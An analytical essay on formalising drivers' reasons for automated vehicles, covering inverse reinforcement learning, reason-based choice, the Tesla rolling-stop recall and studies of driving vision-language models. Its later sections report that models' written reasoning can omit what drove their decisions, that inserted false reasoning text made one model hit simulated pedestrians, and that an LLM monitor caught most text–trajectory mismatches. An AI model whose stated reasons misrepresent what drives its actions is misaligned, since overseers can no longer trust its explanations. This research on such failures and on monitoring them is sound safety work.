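In reinforcement learning, a program learns behaviour that earns a high score under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task where it is hard to specify how to trade off different aims. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, so the algorithm only has to find the weights.

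*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the method to motorway driving, on the assumption that a driver generates several possible trajectories, evaluates them and selects one. For the cyclist case, the procedure would be:

1. Record what drivers do behind slow cyclists.
2. For each recorded trajectory, generate others that the driver could have taken from the same position.
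3. Describe every trajectory $T$ by a list of features $f(T)$, such as seconds of delay and seconds over the line.
4. Assume that drivers choose better trajectories more often, but not always, according to the rule
$$P(T) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot f(T)}}{\sum_{T'} e^{\,w \cdot f(T')}},$$
where $w$ is the list of weights and the sum covers all the available trajectories.
5. Find the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

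Suppose that on one road overtaking takes five seconds over the line and saves 590 seconds, and that 80% of drivers overtake. On a second road it takes the same five seconds but saves only 60, and 20% overtake. (These percentages are invented.) Under the rule above, odds of 4 to 1 require a difference in score of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If $w_d$ is the cost of a second's delay and $w_\ell$ the cost of a second over the line, then

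$$590\,w_d - 5\,w_\ell = 1.39, \qquad 60\,w_d - 5\,w_\ell = -1.39.$$

The solution is $w_d = 0.0052$ and $w_\ell = 0.34$, so these drivers treat one second over the line as equal to about 65 seconds of delay. This trade-off comes from the data, whereas somebody had to choose it in the weighted sums and rulebooks.

Finding it requires data from both roads, though. On the first road alone, a model in which drivers give the line no weight ($w_\ell = 0$, $w_d = 0.0024$) fits just as well. The calculation also assumes that the weights are the same on both roads. The motorway study assumes constant weights too, on the grounds that motorways have a simple structure and settled driving patterns. But a driver's weights may change over time, since someone who is patient after one minute behind a cyclist may not be after ten.

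The researcher still chooses the features. If some drivers overtake to relieve the cyclist's discomfort, but no feature represents that discomfort, the algorithm will attribute their overtaking to something else, probably a dislike of delay.

### Selfishness as an angle

Psychologists use "social value orientation" for the way a person weighs her own rewards against someone else's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle $\varphi$. If $r_1$ is a driver's own reward and $r_2$ is the other driver's, she maximises

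$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, r_2.$$

At 0° a driver considers only herself, at 45° she counts both drivers equally, and at 90° she considers only the other driver. At −45° she is competitive and counts the other driver's loss as her own gain.

The researchers learned the rewards by inverse reinforcement learning from recordings of a highway in the United States. Since each driver's best plan depends on what the others do, they model driving as a game and compute its Nash equilibrium, a set of plans from which nobody gains by deviating alone. The software tries several angles for the other driver and keeps the one whose predicted trajectory best matches her actual movements. On 92 recorded merges, the prediction errors were as follows, relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes:

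| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.000 |
| Game in which everyone is selfish | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| Game with a continuously updated angle | 0.753 |

About half of the 25% improvement comes from giving each driver a fixed angle, and about a quarter from letting the angle change. Letting it change makes the angle harder to interpret as a trait of the driver. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, the second driver's estimated angle is selfish after two seconds, becomes more prosocial by the fifth as she drops back to open a gap, and is selfish again once the first car is in. People's characters don't change that quickly, and she may have slowed out of courtesy or because she noticed the other car late and braked to avoid it.

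Merging drivers also had more competitive angles than the drivers they merged in front of. Again, this could reflect their situation more than their attitudes, since a driver whose lane is ending has to push in somewhere.

In the cyclist case, the angle depends on what the researcher assumes the cyclist wants. Suppose overtaking is worth 1 to the driver and staying behind is worth 0 to both of them. If overtaking is worth −1 to the cyclist, a driver who stays behind must have an angle above 45°, which makes the driver very considerate. If it is worth +1 to the cyclist, because the cyclist dislikes being followed, the same driver must have an angle below −45°, which makes the driver spiteful. The formula also has no separate term for the law, so a driver who stays behind out of respect for the double line is represented as someone who is rewarded for obeying.

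Research on predicting traffic has since turned largely to neural networks trained on much larger sets of recordings, so a 25% gain over a simple baseline in 2019 is weak evidence of how well current models predict. These networks usually have no single number that anyone could read as a driver's motive.

### Motives as bundles of properties

A weighted sum assumes that each consideration contributes separately. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, offer a more general representation of an agent, consisting of the set of properties that motivate her and a ranking of bundles of those properties. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, apply it to observed choices and let the motivating properties vary with the context. If $x_K$ is the bundle of motivating properties that option $x$ has in context $K$, the agent chooses

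$$C(K) = \{x \in K : x_K \geq y_K \text{ for all } y \in K\},$$

which means the options whose bundles rank highest.

Suppose a driver behind a cyclist is motivated by two properties of her options, "crosses a solid line" and "loses time". If the line is solid and she prefers losing time to crossing it, she stays behind the cyclist. If the line is broken, overtaking has neither property, and she overtakes if she prefers an option with neither property to one that loses time.

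Weighted sums are a special case of the general ranking in which each property has a fixed weight. The general ranking also covers the holist's cases, in which a property's weight depends on the context. For instance, if there is a red light just beyond the cyclist, losing time may make no difference to how a bundle ranks.

Not every pattern of choices fits this representation. Dietrich and List prove that, relative to a given list of possibly relevant properties, it exists exactly when the choices meet two conditions:

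- In any context, the agent treats options with the same listed properties alike, choosing all of them or none.
- Suppose a bundle is available and, for each bundle now on offer, there is some context in which she chose the first one while the other was available. Then she chooses the first one now.

A driver would violate the first condition if she accepted one overtake but refused another that spent the same time across the line, left the same gap and avoided the same delay. That would suggest the list omits something she responds to, such as a hill. She would violate the second condition if she overtook when her only alternative was to stay behind, but stayed behind when she could also squeeze past within the lane. A modeller could keep the representation by adding a property of the context, such as whether squeezing past is an option, which could remind her how vulnerable the cyclist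 is.

If the list includes properties as specific as "is this overtake on this road at this moment", any set of choices satisfies both conditions, and the theory explains nothing. Dietrich and List therefore want to limit the list to properties that could plausibly matter to people.

Even a sensible list of possible reasons can allow several explanations of the same behavior. Suppose a driver overtakes cyclists across solid lines except when a police car is in view. The police car may make her think about the law, which she otherwise ignores, or she may always care about being caught. Both explanations fit these choices, but they predict different behavior near an obviously empty police car, which might still remind her of the law but has no one in it to catch her.

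Schwarz (2023), in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that we can't tell from a person's choices which properties are their reasons. If coffee always comes in red cups and tea in blue ones, a preference for red cups predicts the same choices as a preference for the taste of coffee. He also thinks that Dietrich and List model only the things that matter in themselves, while people also give reasons that matter because of what they imply. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella because a person wants to stay dry, and an empty oncoming lane is a reason to overtake because of what it implies about the risk.

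### Three drivers behind the cyclist

On the Delft road, overtaking always means crossing a solid line and entering the oncoming lane, and it always saves time. Three hypothetical drivers weigh these facts differently. The numbers are each driver's score for overtaking compared with staying behind.

| Driver | Time saved | Crossing the line | Danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding | +6 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
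| Fearful | +6 | −1 | −10 | −5 |
| Unhurried | 0 | −3 | −2 | −5 |

Each of them has a total of −5, so the rule from inverse reinforcement learning gives each a 0.7% chance of overtaking. A researcher will find no difference between them, however many hours of their driving she records on this road.

This kind of ambiguity has been known since the beginning of the field. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which observed behaviour is optimal. For a single choice between staying and overtaking, the set contains every list of weights for which

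$$w \cdot f(\text{stay}) \geq w \cdot f(\text{overtake}).$$

All three drivers' weights satisfy this, as do weights of zero, under which every action is equally good. The algorithm therefore needs another principle for choosing among them. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the early methods looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the zero weights, but the choice among the others then depends on the method as well as the driver.

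*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) confirms that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. It offers a way to resolve this for problems with entropy regularisation, where choices are noisy in roughly the way the exponential rule describes.

Different scenes would separate the three drivers. The table shows their chances of overtaking if one fact changes and their weights stay the same.

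| Scene | Law-abiding | Fearful | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original road | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Broken line | 99% | 2% | 12% |
| Solid line, but no danger | 2% | 99% | 5% |
| Overtaking saves twice as much time | 73% | 73% | 1% |

Ordinary traffic may not supply these scenes, because road authorities tend to put solid lines where overtaking is dangerous. A simulator can separate the line from the danger, as can a stated-choice survey, in which people compare descriptions of two overtakes and say which they would make. But survey respondents lose no time behind the cyclist and run no risk.

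None of these scenes distinguishes respect for the law from fear of a fine, but interviews might. Dietrich and List allow verbal reports and even measurements of brain activity as evidence about motives, and suggest that people may know which properties they care about better than they know what made them care. A driver may say that she stayed behind because of the line, without realising that she noticed it only because of the police car. Drivers who feared a fine may also claim that they acted out of respect for the law, because it sounds better.

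### When drivers make mistakes

All of this assumes that drivers mostly choose what they prefer, with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is then $\pi = p(R)$. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.

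A driver who stays behind a cyclist might like obeying the law and choose what she likes most. She might instead hate obeying it and always choose what she likes least, or want nothing and follow cyclists out of habit. All three descriptions can give the same predictions in every possible scene, so more recordings of her driving won't show which is right.

Scientists often settle such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The absurd descriptions are among the shortest, because a plausible account of human biases takes a long program. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so the driver who hates everything she seems to like is about as simple as the sensible one. (The argument depends on using a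 "reasonable" programming language, a term that has no agreed definition.)

Drivers' smaller errors are a more practical problem than the possibility that they systematically choose what they hate, which nobody designing a car would believe. Suppose a driver follows a cyclist for ten minutes on a road with a broken line. She may not mind the delay, or she may hate it and overestimate how much clear road she needs to pass. Both explanations predict her driving on that road equally well. But an automated vehicle that adopted her preferences and measured gaps accurately would stay behind the cyclist if she doesn't mind the delay, and overtake at once if she hates it.

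A researcher could test the second explanation on longer straights, but only by assuming a particular kind of error, such as the driver always doubling the distance she needs. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them, and compare the problem to Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

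### The rolling stop

A model could identify drivers' preferences perfectly and still be a bad guide to how a vehicle should drive. Every driver has to stop at an American all-way stop, but many slow down and roll through if nobody else is there. In October 2020, Tesla added a function that did the same to the test version of its Full Self-Driving software.

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the car could pass through a junction without stopping, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), if seven conditions held. The driver had to have enabled the function, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. The car also had to have enough visibility, detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and detect no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed,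 the car stopped.

They have the same form as the exceptions the British government wrote into its rule on solid lines, but Tesla wrote these conditions itself. Motor Authority, a car news site, reported that rolling through a stop sign violates the law in most states.

Tesla met twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in January 2022 before deciding to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused. NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), the letter acknowledging the recall, states that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla called the function a safety defect, although the company had designed it on purpose.

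Neither Tesla nor NHTSA says how common rolling stops are among human drivers, and neither the recall report nor the regulator's letter contains the defence that everybody does it. An algorithm trained on recordings of drivers who roll through would infer that they place little value on a complete stop. That may be true, but Tesla was still not allowed to program its cars to do the same.

Despite the recall, someone could still argue that a complete stop achieves nothing under Tesla's seven conditions and that the law should have an exception. That argument would have to rest on visibility and speed, since the number of drivers who roll through is not evidence that it is safe. Tesla also wrote this function as explicit conditions, so the company copied a common habit directly, and the recall does not show a failure of inverse reinforcement learning. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a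 recall of all 362,758 vehicles with the test software, and incomplete stops were again among the faults.

Dietrich and List draw the general distinction between explaining a choice and justifying it. Their formulas can also represent justification if normative reasons replace the motivating ones and the preferences a person ought to have replace her actual ones. But the model then no longer has to fit recorded choices.

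### What fitted models are good for

Learning from behaviour only partly removes the need to list reasons in advance, which is the advantage usually claimed for it. Researchers don't have to set the weights, and they can correct their list of features, because a feature that makes no difference to how people drive gets a weight near zero. They can also learn from people they haven't interviewed, including cyclists, who show something about what they want by speeding up or moving towards the kerb. But the method can't give weight to a feature that nobody included. A neural network can find its own features, but an inspector may be unable to read the resulting model.

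The better argument for human-like driving is that other road users react to what they expect. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian incidents in which human drivers rear-ended the automated vehicle in 57% of crashes, often because it did something they did not expect. They therefore define socially compliant driving as driving that others can predict, and conclude that an automated vehicle should behave as much like a human as possible.

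That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If the driver behind expects a car to roll through a stop sign, that is a reason for the car to brake early and gently so that he has time to react, but it does not follow that the car should roll through. Similarly, if a fitted model predicts that the driver behind the Tesla will pull out to pass both the Tesla and the cyclist, that is a reason for the Tesla to wait, even on a British road where it could lawfully overtake the cyclist itself.

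## Reasons given in words to a vision-language model

Score functions, rulebooks and fitted weights all turn a reason into something a computer can calculate with. A vision-language model can instead be given the reason in words. An engineer might write in the model's instructions (the prompt) that the cyclist should not feel threatened, add a picture of the road, and ask whether the car should overtake. She needs no proxy, threshold or weight, and her words apply even to situations she never thought of. But nobody can calculate the model's answer from the instructions, so she has to ask many times and see whether the answers change when the reasons do.

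### A formula for the test

CARE-Drive, the Delft group's method for doing this, formalises the test and leaves the reasons informal. Suryana and colleagues write the model as a function $f$ that takes a scene $S$ and an instruction $I$ and returns a decision. They compare two decisions:

$$D^{(0)} = f\big(S, I(\varnothing, T, L)\big), \qquad D^{(+R)} = f\big(S, I(R, T, L)\big).$$

$R$ is the text of the reasons, $T$ is the prompt's instruction on how to think, and $L$ is the permitted length of the model's explanation. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the prompt contains no reasons. If the decisions differ consistently when only the reasons change, the text of the reasons caused the difference.

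In the formula, $R$ has no internal structure, but the text it stands for does. The text lists the 13 categories from the expert interviews as a policy in which avoiding physical harm always comes first. The model weighs the other categories against one another using stated principles, but nobody has specified how this weighing works.

Suryana and colleagues call the reasons outcome-neutral because they do not include the experts' decision. But the policy lists obeying the law as one consideration to weigh against others, which already implies that other considerations can outweigh the rule against crossing the double line. A policy that ranked the law equal to physical harm could use the same 13 categories and would presumably keep the car behind the cyclist.

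The scene consists of an image from a driving simulator and a list of facts. The list gives the cyclist's speed (13 km/h), the car's distance behind her (10 m), how long the car has been following her (24 seconds), and whether another car is approaching or following.

### From 0 to 30 out of 30

The researchers tested three models from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Because the models' answers vary at random, they ran each condition 30 times. Some prompts asked directly for a decision, while others told the model to reason step by step (chain of thought) or to work through both options and compare them (tree of thought). The table shows how many of the 30 runs ended in overtaking when the opposite lane was empty.

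| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, comparing options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

When given no reasons, no model ever overtook, even when told to reason step by step or compare options. The increase from 0 to 30 is far too large to be chance, so the text about reasons clearly changed GPT-4.1's decision.

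It is less clear which part of the text did so. The researchers always gave all 13 reasons together. They did not try adding reasons that favour staying behind, or replacing the list with an equally long text about something else. GPT-4.1 may have responded to the cyclist's discomfort, or only to the permission to weigh the law against other things.

The researchers also used this first round to calibrate the prompt, looking for the set-up that most often matched the experts' verdict. They describe that verdict as a clear majority for overtaking, although only six of the 18 experts plainly recommended it. GPT-4.1 matched it in all 30 runs with both ways of reasoning, so the researchers kept those two set-ups and dropped the others. Selecting set-ups for agreement is a sensible way to find a stable prompt, but it makes their agreement weak evidence that reasons bring models into line with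 experts. Nano received the same reasons and overtook in at most 11 runs.

### The same scene, with different results

The two remaining set-ups were then tested in three scenes, both with no limit on the length of the explanation and with an instruction to keep it to a few sentences. The table gives the percentage of runs in which GPT-4.1 overtook.

| Scene | Step by step, no limit | Step by step, few sentences | Comparing options, no limit | Comparing options, few sentences |
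|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite lane empty | 50 | 97 | 77 | 97 |
| Oncoming car | 30 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Lane empty, car behind | 17 | 10 | 40 | 3 |

The first row repeats the scene in which both set-ups had just scored 30 out of 30. Suryana and colleagues say in their method description that explanations in the first round had no length limit, but in their results that they were limited to a few sentences. The numbers fit the second statement. A set-up that overtakes 97% of the time will often score 30 out of 30, whereas one that overtakes half the time would do so in about one in a billion sets of 30 runs. The perfect score therefore seems to depend on short explanations. Given the same reasons in the same scene, GPT-4.1 overtook in only 15 of 30 runs when it reasoned step by step with no length limit.

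The second row shows a problem with the standard. The experts judged a case in which the opposite lane was empty, and those who accepted overtaking required the lane to be clear. Suryana and colleagues also apply this verdict to the case with an oncoming car. They write that the set-up that compared options "remains strongly aligned with expert judgment" because it overtook in 93% of runs, and they chose it for the next stage partly for this reason.

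Overtaking may still have been safe. The oncoming car was 8.5 seconds from a collision once the overtaking car was in the opposite lane, and the researchers cite a study in which drivers passed cyclists with an average margin of 3.3 seconds. But no expert had endorsed overtaking here. If the experts' condition applies, the right answer was to stay behind, and the selection favoured the set-up that gave the wrong answer more often.

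The researchers later connected the chosen set-up to a simulated car, this time with short explanations. The car overtook when the lane was empty and stayed behind when a car was coming. They count this as confirmation too, although in another experiment they treat overtaking with an oncoming car as a success.

### What moved the decision

In the second stage, Suryana and colleagues kept GPT-4.1, the instruction to compare options and the image of the oncoming car the same, and varied five factors in the text. They ran every combination 30 times, which gave 3,600 answers, and summarised the answers with a logistic regression. This estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of overtaking (the probability of overtaking divided by the probability of staying behind).

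In the reference case, the oncoming car is 1.7 seconds away, nobody is behind, the passenger is not in a hurry, the car has followed for 12 seconds, and the explanation has no limit. The regression predicts a 12.4% chance of overtaking in this case.

| Change from the reference case | Odds ratio | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Car behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
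| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The first result is the study's best evidence of tracking, because a longer gap makes overtaking safer and GPT-4.1 overtook more often when the gap was longer. The regression is only a rough summary. It predicts overtaking in one run out of eight with a car 1.7 seconds away, but the observed rates at that distance were close to zero.

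The effect of the car behind is harder to interpret. Here it nearly quadrupled the odds of overtaking, which Suryana and colleagues attribute to social pressure. In the earlier round, when the oncoming lane was empty, it made overtaking less likely in all four set-ups. The same reason can count for or against overtaking depending on the situation, but it is hard to see why a driver waiting behind would be a reason to pass the cyclist only when another car is coming the other way.

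A passenger in a hurry more than halved the odds of overtaking the bicycle (odds ratio 0.42). Suryana and colleagues expected the opposite because people under time pressure drive more assertively. That is evidence of what motivates drivers, so a model that disregarded the hurry, with an odds ratio of 1, might track the normative reasons better. Here, however, the hurry counted against overtaking, and being late is not a reason to stay behind a bicycle. Perhaps the texts GPT-4.1 learned from mention hurried drivers mostly as a warning.

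The result for following time is weak evidence either way. The values ranged from 12 to 24 seconds, all above the 10 seconds at which the researchers now place the start of the cyclist's discomfort (their supervision framework had used 5). Another 12 seconds might not change a patient human's decision either, and the delay in the original case was ten minutes.

Requiring a brief explanation had the largest effect, even though the length of an explanation is not a reason for or against crossing the line. It divided the odds in favour of crossing by about 66, while going from the shortest to the longest gap to the oncoming car multiplied them by 20. With the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the regression's estimate of the probability of crossing falls from 74% to 4% when the model has to be brief.

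The model works through a problem by writing, so a length limit resembles having less time to think, and people also decide differently when rushed. This could explain why the two answers differ, but not which of them reflects the reasons. The limit did not simply make the model cautious, since it made overtaking more likely when the lane was empty. The longer answers also took 17 to 20 seconds to produce, so with a gap of 8.5 seconds, the oncoming car would have passed before the model finished answering.

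All 3,600 prompts contained the 13 reasons, so the second stage can't show whether GPT-4.1 responded to the gap because of them. Suryana and colleagues say in their abstract that the method assesses whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but say in their discussion that they claim no causal relationships. The two stages seem to support limited causal claims. The first supports a claim about the text as a whole, since nothing else changed, and the second supports one about facts in the scene. Neither supports a causal claim about any particular reason.

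Newer models such as GPT-5.2 were available, but the researchers left them out because of access and cost, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on a newer model. The same method would work without changes, but there is no good reason to assume that the odds ratios would stay the same.

### Why the explanation doesn't settle the matter

Reading the model's explanations is not enough to establish which reasons affected its decisions. In CARE-Drive, the researchers checked 360 explanations from the three scenes, and in every one the model acknowledged that crossing the line was illegal. It did so both when it chose to overtake and when it chose to stay behind, so the acknowledgement cannot account for the difference.

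A language model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, a problem known since 2023, when Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Turpin and colleagues found that biasing cues could shift a model's answers by up to 36% without ever appearing in its reasoning. In the same way, a driving model might overtake because its prompt demanded a long answer, but cite the cyclist's comfort in its explanation.

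An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. For example, a driver who overtook a cyclist because she lost patience may later say, and even believe, that she did it for the cyclist's sake.

### Driving models that write before they steer

GPT-4.1 only chose between two options and did not drive. Since 2025, several groups have released vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write a sentence or more of reasoning, and then produce a trajectory. One widely studied family is NVIDIA's Alpamayo. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short "chain of causation", such as slowing down because the light ahead is red, and passes it to a second network that generates about six seconds of movement.

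The model learned to write such sentences from labelled recordings of human driving. A human annotator watches the two seconds before a driver changes what she is doing and lists everything that might matter. He then watches the next six seconds and writes a sentence linking what she did to the factors he listed. AI models such as GPT-5 write most of the labels in a similar way, and people check roughly a tenth of the data.

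The labels are an observer's guess at the driver's motivating reasons, because nobody asks the driver. The instructions tell annotators to prefer proximal reasons to distal ones, for instance a stopped car ahead over the red light that stopped it. Human annotators also discard clips of illegal driving, so a clip of someone crossing a double line to pass a cyclist should be removed before they write down a reason for it.

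NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to reward trajectories that match the text, and reports that this raised consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. Several other groups have since tested the Alpamayo models and competing models.

### Changing the words to see whether the car responds

Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber, tested two Alpamayo models and ORION, a model from another group, by replacing each model's reasoning with their own text while keeping the images the same. What ORION wrote about speeding up or slowing down agreed with what it did at least 74% of the time, whatever the scene and distance, which at first made it look the most trustworthy of the three. They agreed because both depended on the same images, and the meaning of the text had little to do with it. When the researchers took a passage that made ORION brake and shuffled its words into nonsense, ORION braked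 just as much. When they replaced the passage with the word "depicts" repeated over and over, the effect almost doubled.

Alpamayo 1.5, a newer version, drove in line with its own text less often but responded to what the text meant. On an empty road, inserting a sentence about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model covered in six seconds by about 15 metres, and a sentence about a car shortened it by 20. The researchers then put an obstacle in the simulated road, for which the model had always stopped without inserted text, and told the model that the road was clear. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four runs out of four and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but still stopped for a parked car every time.

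A model that acts on its stated reasons will also act on false ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. They add that the Alpamayo models probably relied on the text more than they otherwise would have because they had learned from real roads, not from this simulator.

The second test used recordings of real roads and found a weaker effect. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited each model's reasoning and measured how far the trajectory moved. They used controls that CARE-Drive lacks, subtracting the effect of rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning, and comparing the effect of changing the meaning with that of deleting the text or replacing it with filler.

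ORION and a fourth model, AutoVLA, responded mostly to whether there was any text. Changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", moved its trajectory by 0.64 m on average, while blanking its cameras moved it by 3.28 m. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled.

That conclusion depends on how much the model should respond to the text. If the text instruction is to move right but the cameras show a wall there, the car should ignore the text. A model that responds only slightly to false reasons may still respond properly to true ones, and this experiment can't show whether it does. The results for ORION and AutoVLA are more damaging, because a model that reacts more to missing text than to reversed text is hardly treating the text as a reason.

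*Lost in Fog* (2026) instead disturbed the camera input to Alpamayo-R1. It reports that when a disturbance changed the model's explanation, the trajectory deviated 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. This is a correlation, and a severe disturbance could easily degrade both the explanation and the trajectory without either affecting the other.

### Checking the trajectory against the text

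A weaker test is whether the car does what its text describes, whatever the cause. Manalu and colleagues applied this test to scenes in which a model's text described a coming move to the left or right. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance.

The measure is probably unfair to Alpamayo because it compares the end of the trajectory with the car's starting position without accounting for bends in the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which the model's stated plan is to nudge left round a rubbish bin, but the car ends up 6.6 m to the right. The lane curves right, and the car did move 1.5 m left within it. AutoVLA may have scored better because more of its stated directions were full turns, where a bend matters less.

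Yu and colleagues judged 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs by hand, taking the road into account. They first asked whether the text was usable at all, meaning that it was true of the scene, recommended something safe and made sense. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they described something that wasn't there or that the images did not support. Of the 100 usable ones, 26 came with a trajectory that did something else. (The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these are not the rates one would meet in ordinary traffic.)

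Failures were most common in the types of manoeuvre that would include the cyclist case. The text was usable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 10 cases of accelerating to overtake. In one case, the model proposed nudging left to overtake a vehicle while another was coming the other way.

Agreement between text and trajectory is also limited evidence that the text influenced the trajectory. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's text can match its trajectory even if the model computes the trajectory without using the text. They compared 200 outputs of Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the trajectories often improved where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a reward for reasoning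 that fits the scene and is consistent from step to step. In altered scenes, such as a road with an obstacle removed, it responded to the change 1.6 times as well as an existing model. This suggests that how strongly the text influences the trajectory depends partly on training.

Mismatches are still worth detecting because, in Yu and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The researchers built a monitor in which a second language model compares the text with the trajectory. The best version, which used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and received the car's position relative to its lane, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. The monitor would not reliably catch a dangerous overtake that the text accurately described, because the text and trajectory would match.

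According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), training and rewards can encourage a driving model to act consistently with the text it generates, but guaranteed constraints come mainly from rule-based software outside the model. For example, a rule might forbid the car to cross the center line to pass a cyclist when an oncoming vehicle is less than a set number of seconds away.

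## Whether a formalised reason still justifies anything

A car can respond reliably to every reason in its software and still act unjustifiably, because the software may contain the wrong reasons. Suppose a car squeezes past a cyclist whenever, and only when, its passenger grows impatient. The car tracks the passenger's impatience perfectly, but whether that counts as meaningful human control depends on which kind of reason the tracking condition refers to, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not specify this.

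### Two readings of the tracking condition

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that most researchers have misread the condition. He cites a 2018 paper by Calvert and colleagues, who use "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour, such as intentions and plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale likewise consists of intentions, plans, values and norms. Veluwenkamp says that, strictly speaking, these are not reasons. He treats a motivating reason as a belief paired with a desire, following Donald Davidson, and a normative reason as a fact, as most philosophers do.

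The difference matters because a car that tracked motivating reasons would carry out a driver's intentions even when they rested on a mistake. Veluwenkamp distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A driver who pulls out because he wrongly believes the lane is empty has made a mistake of fact, while one who thinks a cyclist's slowness entitles him to frighten her has made a normative mistake.

Veluwenkamp's case for the normative reading runs as follows:

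1. Meaningful human control takes much of its plausibility from theories on which people are responsible only if they can respond to reasons.
2. Those theories are meant to explain why people who act under hypnosis or an irresistible addiction are not responsible.
3. An addict does respond to motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes that the drug will produce it.
4. She cannot respond to her normative reasons, such as the better life she would have if she stopped.
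5. So the theories must concern normative reasons, and a tracking condition that relies on them must do so too.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which seems right. Everyone who acts intentionally has a motivating reason, so responding to motivating reasons cannot distinguish people who are in control from people who are not. A car that did whatever its driver wanted would satisfy the motivational reading even when the driver was least fit to decide.

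Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on her own motivations. A reckless driver who cares nothing for cyclists might then have no reason to leave them room. Veluwenkamp answers that many people find this hard to accept, and that some philosophers avoid it by basing reasons on the motivations a person would have under ideal conditions. On that version, recording what drivers actually want would still be a mistake. He allows that others may accept the conclusion about the reckless driver, but then the theory of meaningful human control rests on an assumption that its users should state.

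### Whose reasons they are

The second half of Veluwenkamp's paper is about responsibility and uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-relative reasons, which refer to the person who has them, and agent-neutral reasons, which do not. If a man should visit a woman because she is his mother, the reason is his in particular. If he should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason. In the case of the cyclist, the danger of passing closely is a reason for everyone not to do it, while a passenger's promise to be on time is a reason for that passenger in particular.

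The argument has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when an automated system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in answering that question.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

The framework is therefore incompatible with any moral theory that treats all reasons as agent-neutral, such as classical utilitarianism and many other forms of consequentialism.

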